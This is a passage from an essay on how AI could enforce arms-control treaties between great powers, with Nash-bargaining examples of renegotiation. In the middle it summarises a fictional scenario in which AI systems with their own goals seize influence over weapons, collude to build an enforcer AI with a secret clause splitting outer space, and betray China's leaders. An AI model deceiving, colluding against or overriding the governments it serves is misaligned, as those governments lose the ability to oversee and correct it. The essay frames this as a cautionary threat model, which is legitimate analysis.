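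AI could also help governments bind themselves. A country could delegate retaliation to a system that would act even when retaliating no longer served any purpose. Moorhouse compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, but expects that AI could match its response to the size of the violation. A country could also install a system that would damage the country's own assets if it broke the deal. Its rival would still need to confirm that the system worked as described, and a false alarm could start the conflict that the system was meant to prevent. Leaders may also find such systems too strange to rely on.

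Moorhouse is unsure whether any combination of these would hold, but is "more hopeful than not".

### Could the shared AI enforce its own treaty?

Moorhouse also suggests that the powers jointly build an enforcer, such as an impartial military run by AI. In the past, any force strong enough to police great powers would have been the most valuable thing to capture. He thinks an AI enforcer could be safer, since both sides would design its goals and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check.

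A shared AI could enforce the treaty itself by refusing any order that broke it. If A told it to run at x = 90, it would stay at 65. But A might be able to retrain the system, seize the data centres or build a rival elsewhere. To stop a determined great power, the AI would need control over weapons or most of the world's computing power, and any error in its goals would then be very hard to correct. Governments would be relying on the same engineering to define the bargain and to protect them if that engineering failed.

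AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario about how such an agreement could go wrong. Two AI systems with their own goals, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained influence over several governments' weapons. They negotiate with Elara-3, a system loyal to the United States, and the three design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a public arms-control treaty. They also build into it a secret agreement that gives Deep-2 half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the United States and its allies the remaining quarter.

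Even in the story, factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between the remaining processors. Devices then let auditors confirm that servers are not training AI, so the connections can be restored and the data centres gradually come back online. Once Consensus-1 is running, it does exactly what its designers intended. Only top American officials know about the secret agreement, and China's leaders learn too late that their own AI has betrayed them.

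The story's author explains in a commentary that the AIs were right to trust Consensus-1 because they had designed it. The human leaders trusted it because they thought the treaty was narrower than it was, they could not match the AIs' intelligence, and they saw few alternatives to war. The author also tried to write an ending in which the enforcer protected many nations' interests, but the attempt failed, and the author was unsure whether this was because such an outcome is unrealistic or because of a lack of imagination.

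A joint enforcer protects only the parties that can check its design. If A's engineers build the shared AI and B's engineers can't understand it, B is still relying on A's promise. The story illustrates this weakness, but it is not evidence that the events it describes will happen.

### When a state demands new terms

Even when both sides intend to keep a treaty, a shift in power can lead one of them to demand new terms. Suppose A continues its own research after signing and can now get 140 alone, while the treaty gives it 130, so it demands more. B would get only 10 without the treaty, so it will accept almost any new terms. If the two apply Nash's rule again, x moves from 65 to 80 and B's utility drops from 35 to 20.

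B may foresee this and have reason to sabotage A's laboratories today. If sabotage would leave B with 25, B would end up with less than the 35 it has now but more than the 20 it expects later. A could promise never to renegotiate, but B knows that A will be able to break the promise. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed that an expected shift in power can lead to conflict even when both sides have complete information.

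Moorhouse suggests 20-year agreements, which would at least set a date for each demand. But both countries might race to improve their positions as that date approached, and the agreement could collapse before it expired.

The treaty could instead let a stronger state demand only enough to match what it could get alone. If A could really get 140 alone, x would rise to 70 and B would keep 30. A would then gain nothing from its own research until it could get more than 130 alone, whereas under repeated Nash bargaining each extra point on its fallback raises its payoff by half a point. The limit removes much of the reason to keep racing after signing, but it depends on knowing A's true fallback. A could falsely claim 170, and B would still do better to give in than to leave. B should therefore insist that A open its laboratories to inspectors before any demand for new terms can succeed.
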